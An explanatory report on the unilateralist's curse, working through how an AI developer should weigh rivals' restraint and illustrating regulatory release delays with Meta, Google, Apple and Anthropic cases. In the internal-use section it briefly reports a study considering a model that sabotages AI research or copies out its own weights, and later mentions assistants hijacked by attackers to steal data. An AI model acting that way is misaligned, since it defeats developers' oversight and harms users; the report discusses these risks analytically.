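# Inferring Rival AI Labs' Risk Judgments from Their Observed Restraint

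## Why a developer willing to act alone needs to know what its rivals believe

Suppose five AI developers have each finished a system of about the same ability, and any of them could release it to the public. Four hold back, but the fifth has run its own tests and concluded that release would do more good than harm. It may be right. But if the five companies are about equally competent, and their estimates of the danger differ partly by luck, the one willing to release is probably the one that has underestimated the danger most.

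To correct for this, the fifth developer needs to know what the other four believe. They may have found something in their tests that it missed. Or a regulator may have stopped them, or they may have run short of chips, in which case it can learn little about the danger from their inaction. The developer wants to know each rival's risk judgment, meaning the rival's private estimate of how dangerous the step would be. But most of what it can observe is the rival's restraint, meaning that the rival has not taken the step, whatever the reason.

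### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the standard account of the fifth developer's predicament. When any one of several actors can take a step that affects everybody, someone takes it more often than is good, because the most optimistic actor decides. This is the unilateralist's curse. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

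In the model behind the idea, the step has a true value V, which is positive if the step would do more good than harm and negative if the reverse is true. Nobody knows V. Each of N actors forms an estimate equal to V plus an independent random error, and goes ahead if its own estimate is above zero.

Now suppose that the step is harmful, so that V is below zero. An actor goes wrong only if its error exceeds −V, which is just enough to lift the estimate above zero. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. A single actor then correctly holds back with probability F(−V), and all N of them hold back with probability F(−V)^N. The probability that at least one actor takes the harmful step is therefore

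1 − F(−V)^N.

If V = −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the harm is about as large as a typical error. A lone actor then takes the step about 16% of the time. With four actors, at least one takes it 49.9% of the time, and with five, as in the opening example, 58%. The risk rises because a larger group has more chances for someone to make a big enough mistake, even though no member is more reckless than the lone actor.

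Good steps, by contrast, are almost always taken. If V = +1, the step goes untaken only if all five actors badly underestimate it, which happens about one time in ten thousand.

No actor in this model is selfish or optimistic by temperament, since their errors fall below the truth as often as above it. Bostrom and colleagues compare the result with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about group decisions. In their version, the average of many independent estimates tends to move closer to the truth as the group grows. The highest estimate, which determines whether anyone releases the system, moves further from the truth.

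### The winner's curse and the optimal threshold

The same problem had come up in auctions decades earlier. As Thaler (1988) recounts, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield (Capen, Clapp and Campbell) first discussed the "winner's curse" in 1971. Oil firms were bidding for drilling rights without knowing how much oil lay underneath. According to a book excerpt in Fortune (2025), the engineers noticed that when they won an auction, they usually found less oil than they had hoped. This could happen even if their geologists were right on average, because the company won only where it outbid everyone else, and those were the sites its geologists had been especially hopeful about. Thaler describes a classroom version in which students bid for a jar of coins. Very probably, the average bid will be below the value of the coins and the winning bid will be above it.

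A bidder who understands this bids less than its own estimate, which economists call bid shading. It assumes that it has won, which would mean every other bidder thought the site was worth less, then re-estimates the site's value accordingly and bids that amount.

A developer can similarly ask what a release would be worth if its own estimate were the highest and everyone else thought nobody should act. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much caution this calls for in a simple case. Before anyone looks at the evidence, the release's value, V, follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and each actor's estimate has an error of the same typical size. Each actor goes ahead only if its estimate exceeds a threshold T. The best T is zero for one actor, 0.54 for two and 1 for four. At the best threshold, an actor whose estimate equals T would expect the release to be worth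 nothing on balance if it learned that all the other estimates were lower.

The table shows the benefits and drawbacks of this caution by applying the paper's thresholds to a harmful step (V = −1) and an equally beneficial one (V = +1).

| Actors able to act | Harmful step taken if each acts on any positive estimate | Optimal threshold | Harmful step taken with the threshold | Beneficial step taken with the threshold |
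|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0 | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 29% | 0.54 | 12% | 90% |
| 4 | 50% | 1 | 9% | 94% |

Four actors who follow the threshold cut the chance of the harmful step from 50% to 9%, and they still take the good step 94% of the time. Adding actors now improves the result, whereas before it made the result worse.

However, anyone using this calculation must know how V and the errors are distributed, how many others could act, and that the others are following the same rule. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) concede in an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, that real actors will probably start from different assumptions, share some of their information, and be unsure how many of them there are. All of this plausibly holds for AI developers, who read the same research and run many of the same tests. If five labs' errors were perfectly correlated, the 58%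 would fall back to 16%.

There is also evidence that people fail to make this correction at all. *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (2021) lists cases from mineral rights, book publishing and baseball's market for players, and describes a model of the mistake by the economists Eyster and Rabin. In their "cursed equilibrium", people correctly predict what others will do but fail to see that those actions depend on what the others know. A developer making this mistake might correctly predict that its four rivals will not release, and even plan its sales around their absence, but it would not revise its own estimate of the danger.

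### Three remedies, and a prediction that one of them needs

Bostrom and colleagues propose three ways to avoid the unilateralist's curse. The natural one to try first is for the actors to share their data and reasoning before anyone decides. But this takes time and money, the actors may not know who the others are, and sharing the information is sometimes dangerous in itself. They may also still disagree after sharing everything.

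Alternatively, each actor can adjust its own estimate, as in the threshold calculation. The authors doubt that this will often be feasible, since people are far from ideal reasoners and the value of a real decision seldom comes as a single number.

The remaining approach changes an actor's conduct without changing its beliefs, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". The actor can still believe the step is good but leave the decision to the law, to custom, to a vote or even, in one example, to the tallest member of the group. Each of these arrangements stops the highest estimate from deciding whether the step is taken. Voting does especially well. With five actors and V = −1, a majority wrongly favours the step only about 3% of the time, compared with a 58% chance that somebody takes it when each decides alone.

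AI developers do not vote on one another's releases. As a substitute for voting among actors who cannot communicate, Bostrom and colleagues propose that each actor take a step only if it judges that a majority of those able to take the step would vote in favour. A developer can follow this norm without meeting its rivals or reaching an agreement with them, but it must predict what they think.

That prediction is hard to make. Suppose a lab has only its own estimate, which is positive. This is some evidence that V is positive, and if V is probably positive, the other labs have probably reached positive estimates too. So the lab predicts a majority in favour and goes ahead, just as it would have done without the norm. The authors argue that the norm can still help when predictions are poor, provided the most optimistic actors realise that they are unusually optimistic. But a lab can't learn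 how its view compares with its rivals' from its own test results alone. It needs evidence about the rivals, and often the main evidence is what they have declined to do.

### Whether the curse deserves this much attention

Bostrom and colleagues admit it is not at all clear that following their principle of deferring to a majority would have made things better in the past. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on a discussion forum, builds on this admission to argue that the curse has mostly been beneficial.

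Bostrom and colleagues have several replies. People may remember successful mavericks more readily than those who did damage. People in the past may also have been too deferential for other reasons, so the curse happened to push them back towards the right amount of independence. This second reply is a large concession, because if people are still too deferential, removing the curse by itself could make matters worse, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge in the working paper.

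AI developers show little sign of excess deference, though. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. A company in that position is under pressure to go ahead, whatever its rivals think of the danger.

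Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory and asks where it matters in practice. Often it does not, because institutions catch the mistakes. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, since the later stages of drug development exist partly to find side effects. In his view, the curse matters most in three areas where society lacks such protection: small chances of extreme harm, weakly regulated fields, and new technologies. He puts future artificial intelligence in all three. He also observes that a large technology company can release a product to many people at once, and that regulation is unlikely to remove a very popular product afterwards, even if it harms a large class of people. He makes the modest and reasonable demand that such a company not rely on its own naive first judgment,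 but he does not conclude that it should refrain.

### Two assumptions that AI labs strain

The model assumes that every actor is working for the common good, but AI labs are companies with investors. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, used more than two dozen sources to report on two of the largest labs, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Business Today's *Stop training new models*, which summarises the report, some employees fear that executives could put commercial interests ahead of safety. Bostrom and colleagues note that a self-interested actor can take a harmful step either because what is good for it is bad for everyone else or because it has overestimated its own gain. Self-interest also makes restraint ambiguous, because a company that holds back may have found a danger or may have found that release would be unprofitable.

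The common-good assumption requires that the value of the step not depend on who takes it. Many people in AI development think it does depend on that. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes benevolent preemption, in which a developer believes that its rivals' safety practices are worse than its own and concludes that catastrophe is more likely unless it gets there first. (The paper also calls the resulting rush a unilateralist's curse, but this is a looser use of the term, since the original analysis excluded such cases by assumption.) A developer who reasons this way might agree with its rivals that a system is dangerous and build it anyway. Evidence that the rivals are holding back should matter to this developer too, but for a different reason, which is that there is less to preempt if they are not about to take the step.

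The other strained assumption is that everyone in the group could take the step. A rival that has no comparable system has not decided against releasing one, so it should not be counted in the formula's N. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that some actors cannot take a step today because they earlier judged it a bad idea and stopped developing the ability. Excluding them tilts the remaining group towards the enthusiasts. A lab that abandoned a line of research two years ago because it thought the danger too great now looks from outside like any other lab without a product. Including such a lab also has a drawback, since a company that never built the system may lack the information needed to judge it.

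### The steps a developer can decline

Restraint covers any step that a developer does not take, whatever the reason: a company that is afraid of its own system exercises restraint in this sense, and so does a company waiting for a court to rule. There are four main steps:

- training, which creates the system or makes it more capable
- internal use, in which the developer runs the system inside the company, for example for coding and AI research
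- limited release, to chosen partners or vetted users only
- general release, to any customer or to the public

A developer can decline one of these steps and take another, and each carries its own dangers. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) considers what a model might do on its own initiative while still inside the company, including sabotaging AI research and copying out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic similarly told Axios, according to Business Today's summary, that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe. Some employees in that report want companies to stop training new models altogether, while others think the problems can still be fixed.

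At the end of November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, moved the early training of its next model from November to January, and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that the delays were costly. He also said that the later start to training was a proactive measure and not a response to any safety or security risk. If that is true, a rival who took the training delay to mean that Anthropic had discovered a new danger would have been mistaken.

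## How much a rival's restraint should change a developer's estimate

When four rivals hold back from releasing a system, the weight a developer should give their restraint depends mostly on how likely they were to hold back even if they had thought the system safe. A developer that ignores their restraint may release a system that four competent teams judged too dangerous, while one that treats every absence as a warning may give up a useful product because its competitors were short of chips.

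### Two routes to the same restraint

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each actor's estimate equals the true value V plus a random error. Suppose a rival goes ahead only if its estimate exceeds some threshold T. If nothing else affects its decision, it holds back whenever the error is smaller than T − V. This happens with probability F(T − V), where F is the error's cumulative distribution function.

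Now suppose that the rival may also have an other reason, meaning any cause of restraint that does not depend on its risk judgment, such as a court order or a lack of computing power. This happens with probability s, and the rival then holds back whatever its tests showed. With probability 1 − s it has no such reason and follows its estimate. Altogether,

P(hold | V) = s + (1 − s)·F(T − V).

We worked out this formula for this report as an illustrative extension of Bostrom and colleagues' model, which is the case where s = 0.

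How much the restraint should change the developer's estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of restraint if the step is harmful divided by its probability if the step is beneficial. A ratio of 1 means that the restraint carries no information about whether the step is harmful. As s rises towards 1, so that the rival would almost certainly have held back anyway, the ratio falls towards 1.

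### Four rivals hold back

Suppose the step is worth either +1 or −1, each equally likely before anyone runs a test. Errors follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The developer's own tests give an estimate of +1.

This estimate is exactly right if the true value is +1 and two standard deviations too high if it is −1. An error that large is 7.4 times less likely than no error, so the odds are 7.4 to 1 that the step is good, a probability of 88%. With no other evidence, the developer should go ahead.

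Then it learns that four rivals, each with a comparable system and a threshold of zero, have held back. If none of them could have had another reason for holding back, each would hold back 84% of the time from a harmful step and 16% of the time from a good one. The likelihood ratio for one rival is 84/16, or about 5.3. Likelihood ratios from independent evidence multiply, so the ratio for all four is 5.3 to the fourth power, or about 791. This far outweighs the developer's own evidence, and the chance that the step is good falls to about 1%.

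If each rival instead had an even chance of having another reason to hold back, it would hold back from a harmful step 92% of the time and from a good step 58% of the time. One rival's restraint would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.6 in favor of harm, and the four together would have 6.4. The developer's own ratio is 7.4 in the other direction, so the step would have a 54% chance of being good.

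| Probability of an other reason (s) | Likelihood ratio, one rival | Likelihood ratio, four rivals | Chance that the step is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 791 | 1% |
| 0.5, separately for each rival | 1.6 | 6.4 | 54% |
| 0.9, separately for each rival | 1.07 | 1.3 | 85% |

The possible gain and loss are the same size in this example, so the developer should go ahead if the chance of a good step is above 50%, which happens when s is above about 0.47. A developer who estimates s at 0.4 should hold back with the others, but one who estimates it at 0.55 should release. Few outsiders could estimate s precisely enough to tell those two cases apart.

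One rival's restraint can also show only so much. Even a rival that judged every step correctly would still hold back from good steps for other reasons with probability s, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/s. At s = 0.5, such a rival's restraint can at most double the odds of harm, and at s = 0.9 it can raise them by at most about a ninth. Learning that a rival has excellent safety researchers is therefore of little use if the rival would probably have held back anyway.

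In the formula, s is the probability that a rival has some other reason to hold back, before anyone knows whether it will. Other reasons are more common among companies that did hold back, because that group includes every company with such a reason but only some of the rest. If s is 0.5 and good and harmful steps are equally common, two thirds of the companies that hold back have some other reason. A developer who surveyed past cases of restraint and used this two-thirds share as s would count the other reasons twice. In the worked example, it would arrive at 71% instead of 54%.

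The formula also uses the same s for good and harmful steps, which would be wrong if a government blocked dangerous systems more often than safe ones. If s were 0.6 for a harmful step and 0.4 for a good one, a rival's restraint would have a likelihood ratio of 1.9 instead of 1.6, because the prohibition itself would be weak evidence of danger.

### One cause that stops everybody

The calculation so far treats each rival's chance of having another reason for restraint as independent. But companies in the same country can fall under the same law, and companies with the same supplier can face the same chip shortage. Suppose instead that there is a 0.5 probability of a single shared reason that stops all four rivals. If that reason is absent, each rival follows its own estimate.

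When the step is good, all four rivals hold back about 50% of the time, nearly always because of the shared cause, since four independent underestimates are very rare. When the step is harmful, the shared cause again makes all four hold back 50% of the time. In the other half of cases they judge for themselves, and all four correctly hold back about half the time (0.84 to the fourth power), which adds 25 percentage points for a total of 75%. The combined likelihood ratio is 75/50, or 1.5.

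So the four rivals together now provide slightly less evidence than a single independent rival did, at 1.6. The chance that the step is good rises back to 83%, close to the 88% the developer had before looking at anyone else.

Restraint by more rivals would not strengthen the evidence. If ten held back, the ratio would fall to 1.2. Ten separate judgments rarely all come out the same way, even when the step is harmful, so a unanimous result is better explained by a shared cause that stopped everyone. When four hold back, the developer should already be about 94% sure that the shared cause was present.

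Oddly, if one of the four rivals releases, the developer in this model should become less confident that the step is good. The release proves that the shared cause was absent, which means that the other three declined on their own judgment. Each of their refusals counts against the step by a factor of 5.3, and the release counts in its favor by the same factor. The chance that the step is good therefore falls from 83% to 21%.

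Rivals can share mistakes as well as reasons. If all four relied on the same outside evaluation and made identical errors, their refusals would count as a single refusal. Even with s = 0, the developer's estimate would then be 58%, not 1%.

Real competitors will have some reasons for restraint in common and some of their own. A developer that knows only that each rival had an even chance of having a reason other than risk to hold back can't tell whether its estimate should be near 54% or near 83%. It also has to find out whether the rivals had the same reasons.

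### What a refusal leaves out

Even if the developer could rule out every other reason for a rival's refusal, the refusal would show only that the rival's estimate was below its threshold, not how far below. Rivals with estimates of −0.1 and −3 would both decline, and they would look the same from outside. Yet in the worked example, the first estimate has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and the second has one of about 400.

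If all four rivals had estimates of −0.1 and the developer could see those numbers, it should put the chance of a good step at 77%. If it knew only that they had refused, it would put the chance at 1%. The lower figure is reasonable given only the refusals, because it averages over all the mild and severe doubts that could have led to them. But if all four rivals only narrowly refused, the developer would be far more pessimistic than their estimates warrant.

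The developer also has to guess its rivals' threshold. A rival that corrects for the unilateralist's curse will decline some steps that look good in its own tests. If all four used a threshold of 1, the best value for four actors in Bostrom and colleagues' calculation, each would decline half of good steps and 98% of harmful ones. The likelihood ratio per rival would drop from 5.3 to just under 2, and the developer's estimate would end at 34%. Caution makes restraint more common and therefore less informative, so restraint from a company known for taking chances should be more worrying.

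Rivals may also weigh the benefits differently. V combines the danger of a step with the good it would do, and the model assumes both are the same for everyone. Two real companies could agree exactly about the danger and still decide differently because one has more to gain. A company that already sells a successful product might decline a risk that a newcomer would accept. This acts more like a higher threshold than like one of the other reasons covered by s, since the company's view of the danger did contribute to its decision. An outsider who doesn't know about the higher threshold will overestimate how dangerous the company thinks the step is.

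The stakes can also be lopsided. Armstrong observes that society is badly prepared for rare disasters because memories of them fade. If a bad release would do ten times as much harm as a good release would do good, a developer needs to be at least 91% sure that the release is good. The 88% from its own tests would then be too low even before it considered any rival, and a rival that refused to release might be just as confident, at 88%.

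Finally, product releases are public, but decisions not to release often aren't. The developer in the example knows of four refusals. Suppose two more rivals had built comparable systems and quietly shelved them, each with an even chance of having a reason other than risk. If the developer knew this, its estimate would be 31% instead of 54%. But from outside, those two companies look just like companies that never had a system. The developer can correct for this only by guessing how many companies have quietly shelved one.

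### Whether people draw the inference

All this assumes that a developer connects what its rivals do with what they know. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) studies people who make this connection only partly. Its basic example is a used car with a fixed price of $1,000. The car is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a good car, worth $2,000 to the seller and $3,000 to the buyer. Only the seller knows which. No sensible seller would sell a good car at that price, so any car the buyer can get is a lemon.

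A fully "cursed" buyer correctly expects half of all sellers to sell, but treats the decision to sell as unrelated to the car's quality. Such a buyer values the car at $1,500 and buys it. Eyster and Rabin measure the strength of this mistake with a number χ (chi) between 0 and 1. At χ = 0 a person reasons correctly, and at χ = 1 they learn nothing from what others do. In the car example, anyone with a χ above two thirds buys a worthless car.

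Under their rule, such a person's final belief is an average of the original belief, with weight χ, and the correct updated belief, with weight 1 − χ. In the worked example, a developer with χ = 0.5 who sees four refusals, none of which could have had another reason, should end at 1% but will end at about 45%. At χ = 0.6, the developer will end at 53% and release the system.

Values of that size are plausible. Eyster and Rabin compared their model with data from experiments on auctions, trading and voting. Except in one condition of one experiment, any χ between 0 and 0.6 fitted the results better than the standard assumption of full rationality. They acknowledge that the model makes some unrealistic predictions, and that its results can depend on seemingly artificial choices about how to write down the game.

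In one of their applications, politicians can reveal or conceal facts about their past, and voters know they have this choice. Fully rational voters would assume the worst about anyone who stayed silent, so every politician would have a motive to speak. Cursed voters may not assume the worst, which lets politicians with only mildly embarrassing facts keep quiet. Eyster and Rabin report that a 1989 experiment supports this prediction. If rivals and customers read an AI company's silence this generously, the company would have less reason to explain why it held a system back.

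Eyster and Rabin treat a game with several moves as a single choice of a complete plan, but a developer often watches its rivals for months before deciding. *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) adapts the theory to games played in stages.

Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested the unilateralist's curse in *It Only Takes One*, using eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with 847 more. In some experiments, elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges considered hypothetical scenarios, while in others members of the public played economic games. Everyone who could impose an outcome had the same goal but different information about whether the outcome would serve it.

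Baldava's *Unilateralist* rebuilds one of these games as a computer simulation and describes its rules. One of two boxes, A and B, contains a prize. The group opens A unless at least one member chooses B. Each member gets a private hint that points to one box and has a stated chance, from 51% to 100%, of being right. Beforehand, each member sets the lowest chance at which they would act on a hint towards B.

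This threshold should rise with the size of the group. In Baldava's approximation, the best value is about 75% for three people, 90% for ten and 97% for fifty. Real people hardly adjust, with Baldava's fit to the experimental data giving an average threshold of about 76% in a group of three and 77% in a group of fifty. These are a third party's approximations, not figures from Lewis and colleagues, but they give an idea of the size of the error. If fifty people all used a threshold of 77%, someone would wrongly choose B in more than nine out of ten rounds in which the prize was in A. At 97%, this would happen in about one in twenty such rounds.

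Lewis and colleagues conclude that people often impose an outcome that looks only slightly better on the information they have, even when others might know more. They also conclude that people dislike being solely responsible for a bad result, so they sometimes decline a step that seems desirable. The first tendency is usually stronger, so people impose outcomes too often. The second reduces the problem when only a few people can act and they know the stakes are high.

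There are few leading AI developers and the stakes are high, so they may be closer to this exception than to the general rule. That would be good for safety, but it would make the inference harder, because a company that declines a release for fear of being the only one blamed may have judged the release to be good. The box game also doesn't test how well people learn from refusals they have seen, because its players choose without knowing what the others have done. Players might find it harder to overlook four refusals they had seen than four they had only imagined.

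### Whether rational actors escape the curse

A forum post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, argues that the unilateralist's curse afflicts only people who reason badly. In its example, taken from Bostrom and colleagues, several scientists have accidentally created a dangerous virus, and any of them could publish the discovery. Each has a private impression that publishing would be either good or bad, and all the impressions are equally likely to be right.

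Suppose that five scientists each follow their own impression of whether publishing would help, and that impressions are right 75% of the time. A scientist with a good impression can reason that their choice matters only if the other four stay silent, which happens only if all four have bad impressions. One good impression against four bad ones leaves less than a 4% chance that publishing would help, so the scientist should stay silent too. The scientist needs no information about the others to reach this conclusion. Following one's own impression is therefore not an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that nobody would gain by abandoning alone.

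But if everyone reasons this way, everyone stays silent whatever their impressions, and nobody can learn anything from silence. A scientist with a good impression should then publish after all. The post's solution is for scientists with bad impressions to stay silent and those with good impressions to publish with some probability, which is about 15% for fifteen scientists whose impressions are right 75% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues had already pointed out, in a note to their working paper, that the best strategy can be to act on a favourable signal only some of the time.

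"Escape" overstates the result. With fifteen scientists, a harmful paper still comes out about 43% of the time, and a useful one goes unpublished about 18% of the time. That is much better than the 99% chance of a harmful publication when everyone follows their own impression. But a majority vote would get either case wrong less than 2% of the time, which is why the post recommends collaboration.

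Restraint is weaker evidence when rivals are rational. If the fifteen scientists naively followed their impressions, each one's silence would have a likelihood ratio of 3. Under the rational strategy, most scientists with good impressions also stay silent, and the ratio drops to about 1.08. The combined silence of the other fourteen then carries only as much weight as one scientist's own impression. A developer would need to know how its rivals reason to choose between these ratios.

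The argument also relies on the strong assumptions that the scientists have the same prior beliefs, form independent impressions, and want the same outcome. Each must know how many others there are and expect them to reason the same way. The post defends the shared prior as a simplification that its main conclusion does not require. The assumption of a shared goal is harder to defend for companies that compete for customers and investors.

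Bostrom and colleagues make a related point using a theorem by Robert Aumann. It shows that rational people who start from the same prior beliefs cannot disagree if their current estimates and their rationality are common knowledge. Labs that met these conditions would all have the same estimate, so none would be the most optimistic and the curse would vanish. But a lab's restraint falls well short of making its estimate common knowledge, and Bostrom and colleagues also regard the assumption of identical priors as problematic.

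The post cites two studies on whether real people are this rational. In a jury experiment from 2000, individual behaviour tracked the strategic considerations, but the theory predicted group decisions less well. The other study found that firms were impressively rational when bidding in federal auctions. Eyster and Rabin examined data from the jury experiment and found some direct support for their own model in large juries, but none in small ones. They also found that, after accounting for how costly each error was, people made the errors that cursed reasoning predicts more often than other errors.

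The auction result may not carry over to AI. An oil company that bids too much finds out when it drills, and it can bid more carefully next time. A developer deciding whether to release its most capable system has made few such decisions before. If the danger is a small chance of a very large disaster, the developer would learn little from even a long run of harmless releases about whether it had paid enough attention to its rivals.

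## Holding back because of law and government orders

A company can be confident that its system is safe and still keep it off a market because selling it there might break the law. Outsiders can check for a legal reason more easily than for most other reasons unrelated to safety, because laws are public and usually apply only within certain borders.

### How legal risk works

A company can decide to delay a product because of legal risk without estimating how dangerous the product is. Suppose a company with yearly revenue of $100 billion expects to earn an extra $500 million a year in profit by adding an AI assistant to its phones in the European Union. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest technology platforms, allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, which would be $10 billion for this company. A 5% chance of the full fine would cancel the first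 year's gain. If the company expects regulators to clarify the rules within six months, waiting costs it about $250 million and may remove most of the risk.

Unclear law may deter a company as much as strict law does. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects personal data, is older than today's chatbots, and regulators took years to work out how it applies to a company that trains a model on people's posts.

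*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, usually data protection. They attribute nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. These attributions rest on public sources, so a company that gave a false reason could have misled the researchers.

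The GovAI researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any release. But its rules for general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025 and became enforceable a year later, after the period the data cover. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, reports the researchers' warning that enforcement could create new barriers.

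### Google and Meta under data-protection law

In June 2023 Google told the Irish Data Protection Commission, its main data regulator in the EU, that it would launch its chatbot Bard in the EU that week. The deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, said the regulator had received no detailed briefing and no data protection impact assessment, a document setting out the risks to people's personal data. Google postponed the launch, Silicon Republic reported. Bard launched in the EU on 13 July, after Google told users more about how it handled their data and gave them more control over it, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023). These changes did not affect what the model could do.

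Meta's dispute lasted much longer. In May 2024 it announced a plan to train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, including those of European users. In June the Irish regulator, on behalf of other European regulators, asked it to wait. Meta then postponed the European launch of its AI assistant, claiming that the regulators' demands would leave users with "a second-rate experience", according to Tech Monitor.

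A month later Meta went further. It would soon release a multimodal version of Llama, which handles images, audio and video as well as text, but would not offer that model or its successors in the EU. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", and its complaint was about the GDPR rather than the AI Act. Yet it planned to launch the same model in the UK, which has a nearly identical data law. A Meta representative said EU regulators were taking much longer to interpret the law.

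Meta's assistant finally reached 41 European countries in March 2025. McKay's *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities* describes a reduced version that offered chat in six languages. A Meta spokesperson, quoted in TheDayAfterAI's *Meta AI Launches Across Europe with Text-Only Features for GDPR Compliance*, said the launch followed almost a year of talks with regulators and that the company had not trained the model on its EU users' data. Meta has the highest rate of European delays in the GovAI dataset, with about 26% of its releases delayed in the EU and 15% in the UK.

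### Apple and competition law

Apple's objection concerned the DMA. Article 6(7) of that law requires Apple to give other companies access to the same iPhone and iPad features that its own services use, according to the European Commission. In June 2024 Apple said that uncertainty about the DMA would delay Apple Intelligence, its new set of AI features, and two functions that had little to do with AI (MacRumors, *Apple Intelligence Features Not Coming to European Union at Launch*, 2024). By August it had decided to offer the AI features on Macs in the EU after all (Meyer, *Some European users will get access to Apple Intelligence after all*, 2024). The features reached iPhones outside the EU in October 2024 and iPhones in the EU at the end of March 2025.

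The dispute resumed on 8 June 2026, when Apple introduced Siri AI, a new version of its assistant that can search a user's messages and act inside other apps. Apple argued in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that EU regulators would oblige it to let any rival assistant read messages, make purchases and control other apps, even though attackers can hijack such assistants to steal passwords and photos. Apple had proposed introducing a software intermediary over 18 months to limit what rival assistants could do, but the Commission refused.

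Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" because nothing in the DMA prevents the company from introducing new products. He said Apple had asked for an exemption and that granting one would have favoured Siri over its competitors (Geo News, 2026).

Siri AI launched elsewhere in September, and EU customers could use it on their Macs. In early November it was still unavailable on their iPhones and iPads, and Apple had announced neither an agreement nor a start date, according to *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet*. The restriction had also spread to hardware. IBTimes UK's *Apple Launches Two New Products on Friday* (2026) reports that Apple planned to sell its HomeView smart-home display from 13 November in the UK and seven other markets but not in the EU. Apple said it was working constructively with the EU to find a way forward.

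Chinese rules delayed Apple for longer still. Apple began testing Apple Intelligence with developers in China on 4 November 2026, two years after its American launch, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Apple AI tools come to China after two-year delay* (2026). Chinese law requires AI services to register with the internet regulator and process data inside the country. Apple also needed a local partner because the Google and OpenAI models it uses elsewhere are not available there, so the law was not the only obstacle.

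### Withholding a product to put pressure on lawmakers

A company can also hold a product back to bargain over the law. Laurence reports in *Siri AI en Europe* that Mark Gurman, a journalist who covers Apple, believes the company is withholding Siri AI in the hope that frustrated customers will turn against the European rules. Gurman doubts that customers care enough about Siri for this to work. Apple (2025) had already recommended repealing the DMA in its response to a review of the law the previous September.

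It is hard to tell how much of the delay is a tactic. Google's Android system falls under the same duty as Apple's. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), the Commission required Google in July 2026 to open twelve features to rival AI assistants, but allowed it to run a certification scheme for five of them. The Commission was therefore willing to accept some security checks. This counts somewhat against Apple's portrayal of the regulators as unwilling to engage with security, although Apple may have asked for more than Google received.

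The distinction matters little to a developer trying to learn about danger. Withholding a product pressures lawmakers only if their voters want it, so a company that uses this tactic presumably thinks the product is good enough that voters would miss it.

### Comparing regions

If a company withholds a system from one region but sells it elsewhere, it judged the danger low enough to release it. A model that helps criminals break into computers can harm Europeans even if the criminals use it from Texas, so a company that feared this would gain little by withholding the model only from Europe. The model's absence from Europe probably has a local cause, and the most common one is the law.

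A company that has released a system in the United States is about equally likely to withhold it from Europe whether the system is harmful or beneficial, so the withholding has a likelihood ratio of about 1 in the earlier formula. The American release is informative, though, and a developer should count this rival as having released the system.

The correction can be large. In the earlier example, with four refusals and s = 0.5 separately for each rival, the chance of a good step was 54%. Suppose the developer is European and has looked only at its home market. If it discovers that one of the four rivals sells the system in the United States, it should count that rival as a release instead of a refusal, which raises the chance to 91%.

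Comparisons within Europe can narrow down the cause further.

| System | Where the company held it back | Where it offered or planned to offer it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | EU web app, for 71 days | EU programming interface, from the US launch date |
| Multimodal Llama (2024) | EU | UK |
| Apple Intelligence (2024–25) | EU iPhones and iPads | EU Macs |
| Siri AI (2026) | EU iPhones and iPads | EU Macs, and iPhones in other countries |

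Claude 3 Opus, from the GovAI dataset, is an especially clear case. For part of the time it was missing from the European web app, it ranked first in the world on one index of AI capabilities. But European programmers could build products on it from the start, which Anthropic would probably not have allowed if it had thought the model too dangerous for Europe. Meta's plan to release Llama in the UK suggests that the wording of the data law mattered less than how regulators were applying it. Apple's different treatment of iPhones and Macs matches which devices were covered by the duty it was disputing.

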